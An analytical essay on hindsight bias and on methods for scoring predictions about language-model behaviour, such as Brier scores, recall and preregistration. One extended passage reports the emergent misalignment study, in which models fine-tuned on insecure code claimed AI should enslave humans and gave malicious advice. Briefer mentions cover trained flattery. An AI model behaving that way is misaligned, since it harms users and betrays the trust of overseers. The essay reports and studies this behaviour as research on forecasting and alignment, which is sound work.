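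Feeling surprised by an outcome doesn't prevent hindsight bias. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* (2021), people rated events as less foreseeable after learning the outcomes, but their memories of what they had expected still moved toward those outcomes. In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff found that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, though he thought that helping them reconstruct their earlier perspective might. Roese and Vohs, in *Hindsight Bias* (2012), are more hopeful about asking people to think of other explanations for the outcome. The surest remedy is to write the forecast down beforehand and look it up afterward.

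### Remembering the hits

People may forget some forecasts even if they remember the rest accurately. Suppose someone makes 40 predictions about language models and 20 come true. If her readers remember 80% of the hits and 30% of the misses, they remember 16 hits and 6 misses. Her success rate then appears to be 16 out of 22, or 73%, instead of 50%.

Forgetting distorts the record only when readers forget hits and misses at different rates. If they remembered 30% of each, a 50% record would still look like 50%. Remembering 80% of the hits and 30% of the misses multiplies the apparent odds of a hit by the ratio of the two rates, about 2.7. A critic who remembers 80% of the misses and 30% of the hits divides the odds by the same amount.

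| True share of hits | Apparent share to an admirer (80% of hits, 30% of misses) | Apparent share to a critic (30% of hits, 80% of misses) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 53% | 14% |
| 50% | 73% | 27% |
| 70% | 86% | 47% |

An admirer of a bad forecaster and a critic of a good one could therefore report about the same record.

The rates of 80% and 30% are invented, and the evidence that people remember hits better than misses is indirect. Roese and Vohs describe how learning an outcome strengthens memories that fit it and leaves the others inactive. In a study they cite by Louie, people who learned that a company's stock had risen or fallen thought mostly of facts that fitted the outcome. Because this evidence is about remembering reasons for an outcome, it makes selective memory for forecasts plausible but doesn't measure it.

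Selection can also distort the record when everyone's memory is perfect. If 1,000 people each make a guess with a 1% chance of being right, about ten will be right. Those ten can honestly link to their old posts, while the rest have little reason to mention theirs. A reader who sees only those links might conclude that the result was easy to foresee.

### Presenting a later hypothesis as an earlier one

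In *HARKing* (1998), short for "hypothesizing after the results are known", the psychologist Norbert Kerr named the practice of forming a hypothesis after seeing the results and then writing as though it had come first. He cited surveys suggesting that researchers widely engage in at least some forms of it and widely consider it improper.

*When Does HARKing Hurt?* (Rubin, 2017) distinguishes three forms of HARKing, or hypothesizing after the results are known. A researcher may invent a hypothesis to fit the results, find an older one in the literature that fits them, or leave out a hypothesis that the results contradicted. Leaving one out has the same effect on the published record as forgetting a failed prediction.

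When a hypothesis comes from a training objective, the hardest form of hindsight to judge is finding an older hypothesis after seeing the result. A researcher who notices that a model is well calibrated may then cite the old mathematics of log loss, which is a real earlier idea. But readers can't check which other old idea she would have cited if the model had been badly calibrated.

*The Costs of HARKing* (Rubin, 2022) reviews twelve harms that Kerr attributed to the practice and argues that the case for them is weaker than people think. This defense is fair where readers have the data and can test the hypothesis themselves, since a hypothesis formed after the results are known can still be true. It is less help to someone who wants to know how often a method of prediction works, because an explanation fitted to a known result looks like a successful prediction when the order is hidden.

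The predictions for TruthfulQA and the cipher experiments were published together with the results, so readers have to rely on the researchers' memories of which came first.

### Choosing the explanation afterward

Fischhoff's students also rated the relevance of facts in the story differently depending on which outcome they had been told. All of them read that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". On a seven-point scale, students told that the British had won rated this fact's relevance at 5.78, and students told that the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.11.

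Someone who already knows a result can also choose whichever part of a language model's training seems to explain it. Suppose next-word prediction, the mixture of web text, human approval and the last round of fine-tuning each had a 30% chance of seeming to explain any given result. If these chances were independent, at least one explanation would seem to fit 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴). An explanation can seem to fit even when the training stage it cites never took place, as when mode collapse was attributed to RLHF in a model trained without it.

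Usually nobody can say how a result would have looked to informed people beforehand, because nobody asked them. Emergent misalignment is a valuable exception.

### A surprise with a control group

In early 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported that they had fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models to write insecure code without telling the user. The resulting models often gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, including claims that AI should enslave humans, malicious advice and sometimes praise for Hitler. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

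Betley's team hadn't set out to test for emergent misalignment. According to *On Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 essay that collects early reactions, the team had trained the models for an earlier project on whether models can describe their own learned behavior. When asked whether they were aligned with human values, the models gave themselves low scores, so the team checked whether the scores were accurate.

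Before publishing, the team surveyed researchers who did not know the results. The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* describes them as AI safety researchers. They rated how surprising each result would be on a long list that mixed the real results with other plausible ones. Evans summarized their answers without giving figures, saying that they found the real results highly surprising, especially the mentions of Hitler and the hostility to humans.

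After publication, many people on Twitter said that the result was obvious. One called it fairly straightforward that a model trained to undermine people in one narrow area would do so more broadly. Evans replied that researchers who had not seen the results had not expected them. The commenter accepted this and said he disagreed with those researchers.

The survey respondents served the same purpose as Fischhoff's uninformed group. The team also mixed the real results with others, which made it harder for respondents to guess which answer the team wanted. The survey can't show that any particular commenter misremembered, since he may have held an unusual view all along. But it does show that specialists who knew how these models were trained did not generally expect the result, so the claim that "everyone knew" is false. Fischhoff could calculate the size of the gap between foresight and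 hindsight, but nobody can do that here with only a verbal summary of the responses.

People quickly offered explanations that drew on different stages of training. One was that OpenAI had trained GPT-4o both to write secure code and to avoid harmful advice, so fine-tuning it to write insecure code also reversed its training against harmful advice. A commenter known as roon suggested that training selects a chatbot's persona from the characters in the pretraining text. Ben Hoffman, a writer, argued that writing bad code on purpose is statistically linked to other bad behavior in that text, because both are often motivated by a wish to cause harm and we condemn them in the same words. A model that compresses its training text well would tend to learn this link.

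Hoffman's explanation is a good derivation from the training objective, and it may be right. But if the models had written insecure code and remained pleasant otherwise, that would have been just as easy to explain, because the fine-tuning examples contained only code and nothing in their loss rewarded changing answers about anything else. One commenter, Teortaxes, said he would have expected something closer to this, with a general loss of ability and a tendency to volunteer to hack things. Roon said he was not surprised by this kind of misalignment, only by how far it spread from bad code alone. Yudkowsky said he wouldn't have predicted the outcome, and *On Emergent Misalignment* makes the same admission about an explanation it considers sensible.

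Colin Fraser had predicted that interfering with some of a model's preferences would disturb others unpredictably, but he was still surprised. The essay gives him a little credit for being correct, which seems right, because many results would have fulfilled his prediction.

The experiment's other findings do more than its main result to narrow down the explanations. Training on insecure code did not produce broad misalignment when the user asked for the code for a computer security class, which fits an explanation based on harmful intent. Training on lists of "evil numbers" such as 666 did produce some misalignment. This is some evidence against the idea that the model was reversing its post-training, because OpenAI presumably never trained it to avoid those numbers. Fraser suggested repeating the experiment on a model with as little post-training as possible, which would distinguish between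 the explanations better than further argument.

Later results give some support to explanations from pretraining. Quanta Magazine (2025) reported that researchers at Imperial College London had produced emergent misalignment with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports, at higher rates than with insecure code. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that they could partly predict how badly a model would answer particular questions after narrow fine-tuning from the activations those questions produced beforehand. This worked with both the pretrained model and the instruction-following one. So what a model learns in pretraining seems to influence where the misalignment appears. But these predictions required looking inside the network, so they are not evidence that anyone could have made them from the training objective.

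### What did alignment researchers use to predict?

There is seldom a survey that can settle a dispute about an older prediction. In 2019 Rohin Shah and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov argued that a household robot trained by reinforcement learning optimizes only what its reward function specifies, so if its designers forget to include vases, it may break them while cleaning. This prediction is based on the training objective, and they said explicitly that they were not talking about robots failing in unfamiliar situations.

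Matthew Barnett, who had taken part in discussions of AI alignment at the time, later complained that people in the field were playing down what they had once said the problem was, which made their record look better than it was. He imagined a robot, built by 2029, that cleans well, breaks nothing and lets its owner shut it down. He expected many alignment researchers to respond that they had always thought this part would be easy, and asked why almost none of them had written that in 2019. Nobody had built such a robot yet, so his complaint about this example was partly a forecast of how researchers would respond.

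In October 2023 Barnett made a more specific case in a post on what he called the historical value misspecification argument. Earlier writers, including some at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had treated it as very hard to specify human values in a form a machine could use. GPT-4 could already give sensible verdicts on ordinary moral questions, so Barnett concluded that this part of the problem was easier than they had suggested. He stressed that he was not claiming MIRI had thought a superintelligence would fail to understand human values.

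Much of the reply from MIRI's side nevertheless concerned understanding. In an old thought experiment of Yudkowsky's, someone asks a wish-granting machine to get their mother out of a burning building, and the machine blows up the building, sending her body flying out. Readers often take this to mean that machines will misunderstand us. A colleague of Yudkowsky's answered that the machine's poor grasp of language was incidental, and that the makers of a machine that converses well would still have to get the right content into its goals. Yudkowsky said that if anyone had asked back then whether a superintelligence would be very good at predicting human text, he and his colleagues would have said yes.

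That last claim is a remembered forecast, the kind of evidence Fischhoff and Beyth's students gave. Yudkowsky himself wished that someone had archived the old conversations. MIRI's 2014 research agenda is much better evidence, because MIRI already explained there that the problem was not a machine's weakness with language. MIRI's defenders are right about what it expected an advanced AI to understand.

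This reply does not refute Barnett's narrower point. A system can know what people value without anyone having a usable specification of it, and GPT-4 made such a specification look more attainable. How much that should change anyone's mind depends on how much of the difficulty MIRI had attributed to specifying values rather than to making an AI act on them. Nobody seems to have quantified that split beforehand, so each side can now cite the passages that suit it. The same colleague did concede one clear miss. He and Yudkowsky had not predicted that AI would reach the language ability of GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early, before it could match people at science in general.

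Some of the people Barnett criticized responded by assessing their own past views. Shah wrote that when he joined the field in 2017 he had thought of the problem as constructing a utility function for an AI to optimize, and that this was clearly wrong. Christiano listed what he had expected and looked up forecasts he had shared in the fall of 2018, including a 7.5% chance that by 2028 reinforcement learning on short tasks would produce AI capable of transforming the world. He said he had overestimated how much training would rely on reinforcement learning over long tasks. He warned that his reading of his own record was probably very biased, and invited readers to find quotations against him.

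In 2023, Christiano marked his prediction about reinforcement learning as a miss. Someone later asked him whether reasoning models meant he had been less wrong than he thought. The prediction was starting to look better, so his grade depended partly on when he gave it.

### Remembering only the misses

Critics can distort the record as much as admirers do. Barnett's example came from one post, and he acknowledged that he had generalized too broadly about alignment researchers and that Christiano's earlier views looked somewhat better than he had implied. Another participant found an old comment warning that methods for stopping robots from breaking vases might not help with superintelligence. Barnett replied that this was weak evidence, since the commenter was asking for solutions that would keep working as AI improved, not calling the robot problem trivial. The exchange was useful because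 both could read the comment.

Hindsight bias can also make a failed prediction look more foolish than it was. Roese and Vohs describe a malpractice case in which a doctor has missed a tumor on an X-ray. A second doctor, who has seen a later X-ray on which the tumor is unmistakable, testifies that the first should have spotted it. Critics who now find Bender and Koller's claim about arithmetic absurd are like the second doctor, because they know what GPT-3 could do, while Bender and Koller had GPT-2 to go by.

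## How to score such predictions fairly

Scoring predictions fairly requires rules set before anyone looks at the results. Without such rules, an admirer and a critic can each find support for their view in the same predictions. Meteorologists have scored forecasts this way for decades, and most of their methods also work for predictions about language models.

### Listing and judging the predictions

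Fair scoring starts with a rule for which predictions to include. *The track record of futurists seems fine* gives a good example. Its author asked Arb, a research consultancy, to grade predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they are known as the "Big Three" of science fiction, and they are famous for their stories rather than for accurate predictions. Arb collected 475 files covering about a third of their nonfiction and extracted every prediction it could find.

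Heinlein's predictions show why the search has to be thorough. In one place he predicted that people would still be looking for a cure for the common cold, and in another that the common cold, cancer and tooth decay would all be conquered. A reader could make him look either prescient or foolish by quoting only one of these.

A comparable rule for language models might include every paper and post from a fixed period that names a training objective and states what a model will or won't do. People who argue about the record usually work from memory instead. *LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners* (2024) says that claims about what language models would never do have failed repeatedly, and gives "Three plus five equals" as an example. This may well be true, but a list of failures isn't enough to calculate a failure rate, because it leaves out the predictions that held.

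For each prediction, the scorer records the date, the author, the training objective and any stated confidence. The objective matters because a prediction from log loss should get no credit for behavior that reinforcement learning produced. The scorer also has to define what would make the prediction true, including which models it covers, what test would settle it and by when. LabDerIA's *Predictions Ranking Methodology*, a 2026 work in progress, asks forecasters to supply an exact deadline, their own criterion for success and a probability between 5% and 95%. Old predictions rarely include any of these details, so the scorer has to fill them in, preferably before learning the outcome.

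Judges who know the author may also read a vague sentence generously or harshly. It is therefore better to remove the names and have one group rate each prediction's vagueness while another decides whether it came true. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) show why vagueness needs its own rating in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* They gave language models a research community's papers up to a certain date, had them propose up to five ideas, and compared the ideas with later papers. Qwen2.5 models scored higher than GPT-4.1, but their forecasts were broader when checked without regard to outcomes, and the researchers could not determine how much of the lead came from this breadth.

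Arb also rated each prediction's difficulty on a five-point scale, from what people already generally knew to what no trend suggested. These ratings took judgment, and the futurists post disputes the lowering of one from four to three. Asimov and Clarke were right about half the time and Heinlein about 35% of the time. The post calls the overall record "fine", but its author admitted that he had no clear benchmark for what would be good or bad.

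### What a hit rate hides

A reference forecaster provides a benchmark for scoring predictions. Suppose someone gives ten predictions an 80% chance each, and seven come true. Her 70% hit rate doesn't reflect how confident she was.

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, takes her confidence into account. If p is the probability she gave and y is 1 when the event happened and 0 when it did not, then

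Brier score = average of (p − y)²

A perfect score is 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. Each of her seven hits adds (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and each of her three misses adds 0.8² = 0.64. The total is 2.2, which divided by ten predictions gives her a score of 0.22.

Suppose a reference forecaster knows only that about 60% of such predictions have come true in the past, and says 60% every time. Each of the seven predictions that came true adds 0.16 to his score, and each of the three that didn't adds 0.36, for a total of 2.2, the same as hers.

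| Forecasts | Hit rate | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 on all ten | 70% | 0.22 |
| 0.6 on all ten | 70% | 0.22 |
| 0.7 on all ten | 70% | 0.21 |
| 0.9 on the seven that came true, 0.55 on the other three | 70% | 0.10 |

The forecaster in the last row has the same hit rate as the others, but she was much less confident when she was wrong. Meteorologists express such an advantage as a skill score, which is 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's Brier score to a reference forecaster's. If the reference is the forecaster who always says 60%, her skill score is about 56%, and the forecaster who always says 80% scores zero.

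The scorer must also choose the reference forecaster in advance. The person in the third row did slightly better than 0.22, but nobody could have known before the results that 0.7 was the best number to repeat. Ten predictions are also very few. A forecaster whose 80% predictions come true 80% of the time will still get seven or fewer out of ten about 32% of the time. So if her skill is zero on ten predictions, she hasn't shown any skill, but she may still have some.

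The Brier score and log loss are both proper, but log loss penalizes mistaken certainty far more heavily. Someone who says that a model will never do something gives it a probability of zero. If the model then does it, the Brier penalty is only 1, while log loss is infinite and the average stays infinite however good the later predictions are.

Neither score deals well with predictions that depend on the same event. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) give the example of someone in 2023 forecasting American politics in 2025. She can pick a winner for the 2024 election and answer every question as if that candidate had won. If all the questions depend on an election with even odds, she scores either 0 or 1. Her average of 0.5 is worse than the 0.25 an honest forecaster scores, but in a contest with many such gamblers, one of them will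 probably come first.

An analyst who derives ten predictions from one reading of a training objective may in effect be making a single bet, even without intending to gamble. If that reading is right, all ten may come true, so the scorer should count them as closer to one success than ten.

Most predictions about language models come without probabilities, so a judge has to decide whether "will probably" means, say, 0.6 or 0.9. If the prediction fails, the squared error is 0.36 for the first choice and 0.81 for the second. For older predictions, it is usually more honest to report categories and show how the total score depends on them.

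### Scoring what nobody predicted

The hit rate and the Brier score cover only the predictions that someone made. To account for omissions, a scorer can borrow two measures from the study of search engines. Precision is the share of predictions that came true, and recall is the share of important behaviors that someone had predicted.

Suppose a method makes ten predictions, seven of which come true, and judges list 14 important behaviors that include those seven. Its precision is 70% and its recall is 50%. If the judges then add a behavior that nobody predicted, recall falls to 7 out of 15, or 47%, while precision stays at 70%. It is easy to score well on either measure alone. A cautious forecaster who makes one safe prediction can have a precision of 100% and a recall of 7%, while someone who predicts everything she can think of may have high recall and low precision.

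Precision depends on a list of predictions, which a scorer can find by searching. Recall depends on a list of important behaviors, which somebody has to choose. Supporters of this kind of prediction will remember successes such as flattery, while critics will remember misses such as in-context learning. Choosing well-known behaviors can also bias recall in either direction. Some are well known because they surprised everyone, and including them lowers recall. Others are well known because a prediction led researchers to test for them, and including those raises it.

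Recall also depends on how broadly each item is defined. If the judges in the example split in-context learning into four abilities, such as translation and solving word puzzles, and nobody had predicted any of them, recall would fall from 47% to 39%. One remedy is to take the list from material written for another purpose, such as the headings under which developers report their tests of new models. Another is to ask specialists who have not seen the predictions to write the list.

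Defenders of the method can object that it should be judged only on what it was meant to cover, just as a theory of the tides isn't marked down for missing an earthquake. McCoy and colleagues proposed reasoning from next-word prediction partly as a way to find weaknesses worth testing, and failing to foresee a strength doesn't count against that use.

This defense is sound if the author stated the scope beforehand. If she did not, she can narrow it after every surprising result. Many people who reason from the objective also claim more than McCoy and colleagues did. Someone who argues that a model can't do something because it is "just" a next-word predictor implies that the objective determines what it can do. And anyone who uses the method to decide what to test before releasing a model has reason to worry about the questions it leaves out, even if its proponents never claimed it would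 answer them.

It seems fair to count the failure to predict in-context learning before 2018 against the method. The general form of in-context learning follows from log loss and elementary probability, both of which the method already used. A method's record consists only of the predictions people have made with it, so the omission counts even though it was people who never did the calculation.

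### The cases side by side

The table applies two rules to the main cases. Under the strict rule, a prediction succeeds only if it was on record before its author could have known the outcome, was definite enough to be wrong, has held up so far, and included something that a simple rival forecast did not. Open predictions count against the total. Under the lenient rule, a prediction succeeds if it held for the first models on which it was tested, even if it appeared together with the results or explained something already known. Open and untestable claims are excluded.

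| Prediction | Date | Kind of claim | Outcome | Rival forecast | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The probability of the output matters more than that of the input | September 2023, with results | Comparative | Right for GPT-4 | "Unusual text is harder" implies no difference | Lenient only |
| Output probability will matter for later models too | September 2023 | Comparative | Right in 13 of 15 tests | "Like the last model" gives the same answer | Lenient only |
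| Larger models repeat more myths | September 2021, with results | Comparative | Right in 2021, not for later models | "Larger models do better" was wrong, then right | Lenient only |
| New objectives will improve truthfulness more than size will | September 2021 | Comparative | Right by February 2022 | The trend in size says nothing about objectives | Lenient only |
| Base models are well calibrated | 2025, after the pattern was public | Presence | Mostly right | Earlier results give the same answer | Lenient only (retrodiction) |
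| Training on approval could produce flattery | September 2021 | Presence | Right | Common sense gives the same answer | Lenient only |
| Hallucination depends on calibration and on facts seen only once | November 2023 | Presence | Right in small models | "Obscure facts are harder" covers only half of it | Success under both rules |
| RLHF caused the loss of variety in text-davinci-002 | November 2022 | Explanation | Wrong, since OpenAI had not used it | None | Failure (accommodation) |
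| A large enough text predictor will learn tasks shown in its text | February 2019 | Presence | Right by May 2020 | The trend from GPT-2 gives much the same answer | Lenient only |
| In-context learning, before 2018 | None | None | Appeared | None | Omission |
| A pure language model can't add three and five | Spring 2020 | Absence | Wrong within weeks | "Larger models do better" was right | Failure |
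| Errors multiply, so word-by-word models are doomed | May 2023 | Absence | Not so far, with a possible deadline in 2028 | The trend in task length has been right | Open |
| Larger models get worse at certain tasks | 2022 | Comparative | Only four of 11 declines continued | "Larger models do better" was right for the other seven | Lenient only |
| The objective does not limit models to human ability | April 2023 | Presence | No agreed test | None | Can't be graded |

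Excluding the omission, there are 13 claims. Only the prediction about hallucination succeeds under the strict rule. Under the lenient rule, 9 of the 11 gradable claims (82%) succeed.

A different judge could score several entries differently. A stricter judge might require evidence about hallucination from commercial models, which would reduce the strict total to zero. The claim about new objectives fails the strict standard only because Hilton, who helped write it, had also worked on one of the models whose results confirmed it. If he did not know how that model was doing, the strict total rises by one. A judge who ignored the rival forecasts would also count the prediction about output probability in later models. The strict total is therefore between zero and three out of 13.

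The lenient total is just as sensitive to the judge's rules. A judge who gave no credit for retrodictions or for predictions that appeared together with their results would count six successes out of 11 instead of nine. The entry on getting worse with size is also scored generously, because the contest's organizers chose tasks on which larger models had done worse.

Recall depends even more on judgment. The table covers seven behaviors (probability effects, myths, calibration, flattery, hallucination, loss of variety and in-context learning), and emergent misalignment would make eight, since surveyed specialists had not expected it. Only flattery clearly has a dated prediction from before the main evidence, which puts recall at one in eight. Counting OpenAI's 2019 speculation about in-context learning would raise it to two in eight. Most of these behaviors became standard examples because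 someone had derived them from an objective, so a more neutral list might give a lower figure.

Nobody chose these cases by a rule fixed in advance or rated them without knowing the outcomes, so neither 8% nor 82% is an estimate of how often reasoning from the objective works. The two figures differ mostly because a simple count of correct claims leaves out dates and rival forecasts.

### Committing to predictions before the results

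Researchers can avoid most of these disputes by preregistering a study, which means filing its predictions and planned analysis before collecting the data. A time-stamped public registry is best, because readers don't have to rely on the researcher's word.

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) is a good example of how to report such predictions. It is about function vectors, which researchers compute from a model's activations while it reads solved examples of a task. Adding the vector to the model's activations later can make it do the task without the examples. Nadaf predicted a range of accuracy for each of 12 tasks and reports having committed to the ranges before running any model. The paper prints all the ranges beside the averages for six models. The results for half of the tasks are below.

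| Task | Predicted accuracy | Average result | Nadaf's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forming a plural | 30–50% | 95.8% | Falsified |
| Giving an antonym | 45–60% | 81.3% | Falsified |
| Capitalizing a word | 0–5% | 47.3% | Falsified |
| Naming a country's capital | 40–65% | 66.7% | Partly confirmed |
| Naming a broader category | 25–45% | 50.8% | Partly confirmed |
| Reversing a word | 0–8% | 12.6% | Partly confirmed |

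All 12 results were above the predicted range. Nadaf marked six as falsified and six as partly confirmed, so the strict score is 0 out of 12 and the lenient score is 6 out of 12. The line between the two labels is easy to defend, because the six partly confirmed results were at most about 6 percentage points above their ranges and the six falsified ones were at least 21 points above.

Nadaf's full table also shows things that neither score does. Twelve misses in the same direction suggest one shared mistake, underestimating how well the technique works in general. The predicted order of the tasks was much more accurate than the predicted figures. The rank correlation between the middle of each range and the result is about 0.74, where 1 would mean the order was exactly right. Some averages also hide wide differences between models. In naming a broader category, one model scored 8.5% and another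 90.2%, so an average near the predicted range doesn't mean the prediction was nearly right for any particular model.

These predictions were about tasks and the inside of a network, so they don't test reasoning from a training objective. But anyone who makes predictions from a training objective could publish the same kind of table.

A single forecaster can do something similar without running a study. *LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners*, written after OpenAI released o1-preview, lists several claims about model reasoning with the probabilities its author published in June 2024 and the updated ones. The first four claims concern ARC, a set of visual puzzles whose grand prize required solving 85% of them.

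| Claim | June 2024 | Later in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Models keep improving on ARC and a block-stacking puzzle as they grow | 75% | 100% |
| Models alone reach the ARC prize mark before hybrid systems do | 10% | 20% |
| The generation of GPT-5 and Claude 4 reaches it with tools | 60% | 75% |
| The generation of GPT-6 and Claude 5 reaches it with tools | 75% | 90% |
| The current design, with tools, becomes able to do original AI research | 65% | 80% |

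A scorer has to use the figure from before the outcome. The author raised the first claim to 100% because they considered it settled, so only the earlier 75% counts as a forecast, and its Brier penalty is 0.0625. The fourth claim also seems to have come true, since the ARC Prize Foundation reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on the original puzzles. Its penalty is 0.0625 for the author's first figure and 0.01 for the second, so the revision improved the forecast. The last claim is much harder to score, because the author already thought one company's claim to have automated such research was overblown, and reasonable judges could disagree about what counts as "original".

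### Asking people who don't know the answer

An author's own forecast doesn't show what other people expected. DellaVigna, Pope and Vivalt (2019), in *Predict science to improve science*, pointed out that researchers have no systematic way to record the scientific community's views before a study. They proposed collecting predictions from other people first, so that a researcher could compare the result with the average expert prediction instead of with the usual assumption that there is no effect. Predictions collected in advance can also show that a result was unexpected, as they did for emergent misalignment.

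*Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) examines a website that collects such forecasts in social science. The site posted 100 projects between 2020 and 2024 and received 53,298 forecasts, and results were available for 66 of the projects. Forecasters overestimated effects on average, but the average forecast was still a good guide to which effects would be large. Expertise in the field did not make people more accurate, and more confident forecasters tended to be less accurate.

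If the same is true in AI, a survey could include people who don't specialize in language models, and the average answer would be a strong forecast to compare predictions against. Giving an author extra credit for sounding sure would also be a mistake.

Specialists do not seem to be very good at forecasting AI experiments either. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people and models could tell which of two research ideas would do better on a set of benchmarks. On 45 pairs of ideas about language, majority votes by groups of five experts were right 48.9% of the time, about the same as chance. A version of GPT-4.1 that had been trained on 6,000 earlier pairs and could search older papers was right 64.4% of the time. The difference is only seven pairs, but the system also scored 77% on the full set of 1,585 pairs, where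 models without this training did little better than chance.

Later work has had similar success with much smaller models. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes a set of 11,488 pairs and reports that models with 8 billion parameters can outperform the leading general models after training on such comparisons. *SciPredict*, a test of predicting the outcomes of scientific experiments, found that leading models were about as accurate as human experts but poor at judging which of their predictions to trust. These systems learned from past results rather than from derivations, so they would be useful baselines for testing whether reasoning from the objective improves predictions.

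### Models that stopped learning before the result

A language model could also help with old predictions, for which it is too late to survey people. A model whose training text ended in 2019 would have no information about what GPT-3 did in 2020, so its answers might show what an informed reader would have expected. This would be a practical version of Howson's proposal to ask what someone would have believed without the evidence.

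Telling a current model to ignore everything after a certain date is a shortcut that only partly works. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, using nine models and 477 questions from forecasting competitions. They compared questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training with later questions whose answers they could not have seen. Telling the models to use only knowledge from before 2023 removed 48% of the difference in Brier scores. Fischhoff's students had much the same trouble when he asked them to answer as if they had not heard the outcome.

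The later questions might have been harder, so the researchers also compared two models on the same questions from the last three months of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered those months, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose data stopped in September, scored 0.204. On questions too recent for either model's training data, GPT-5.1 was slightly better.

Checking a model's written reasoning for facts from after the cutoff doesn't reveal the leak. Among models trained to reason at length, 98.8% of the written reasoning contained no reference to anything after the cutoff, yet these models had a larger gap than the others.

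Using a model whose training actually stopped early is safer, but its stated cutoff may be wrong. Paleka and colleagues asked a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 for the date Presidents Biden and Xi had met that year. It said it knew of no meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date of November 15. It may have guessed, because newspapers were already discussing a visit in October, but the example shows that a model's denial is weak evidence of ignorance. *OracleProto* (2026) cites evidence that the effective cutoff can also differ between topics. The release date is a firmer limit, since a model can't have trained on text written after its release.

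Web search can leak later information into a prediction, even when results are limited to earlier dates. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, pages about the city's virology institute were prominent, although the institute became famous only later. Some pages are also edited later but keep their original dates.

The question itself can give away the answer. Suppose a forecaster in 2025 had to predict, as if it were 2021, whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. The forecaster could infer that the answer was no, because a yes could not have been confirmed until 2026. Questions written after an event are also often too specific for anyone to have asked beforehand. Asking a model from 2019 whether a text predictor would learn to remove stray punctuation from words after 100 examples would suggest that something like this had happened,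 because the question is so odd. Mixing real results with plausible false ones, as the emergent-misalignment survey did, reduces this problem.

Models trained before the outcomes were known may be too weak to forecast them well. When Wen and colleagues trained GPT-3.5, whose original training data ended in September 2021, on the same earlier comparisons as GPT-4.1, its accuracy rose only from 45.0% to 53.7%. They suspected that it lacked both reasoning ability and recent knowledge of the field. GPT-2 would be weaker still. Someone could train a large modern network only on text from before 2020, but would have to rely on the pages being dated correctly.

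Objective-based prediction can be tested directly on future models. Before a developer releases a model, organizers could list possible behaviors, including some they don't expect, and specify a test for each. One group of forecasters would see how earlier models had scored on those tests. Another would see the same scores and an outline of the new model's training objective and data. Both groups would estimate the probability of each behavior, and the difference between their Brier scores would measure how much the outline helped. If the second group did no better over many models, knowing the objective would not have helped them forecast, however well it explained the results afterward.
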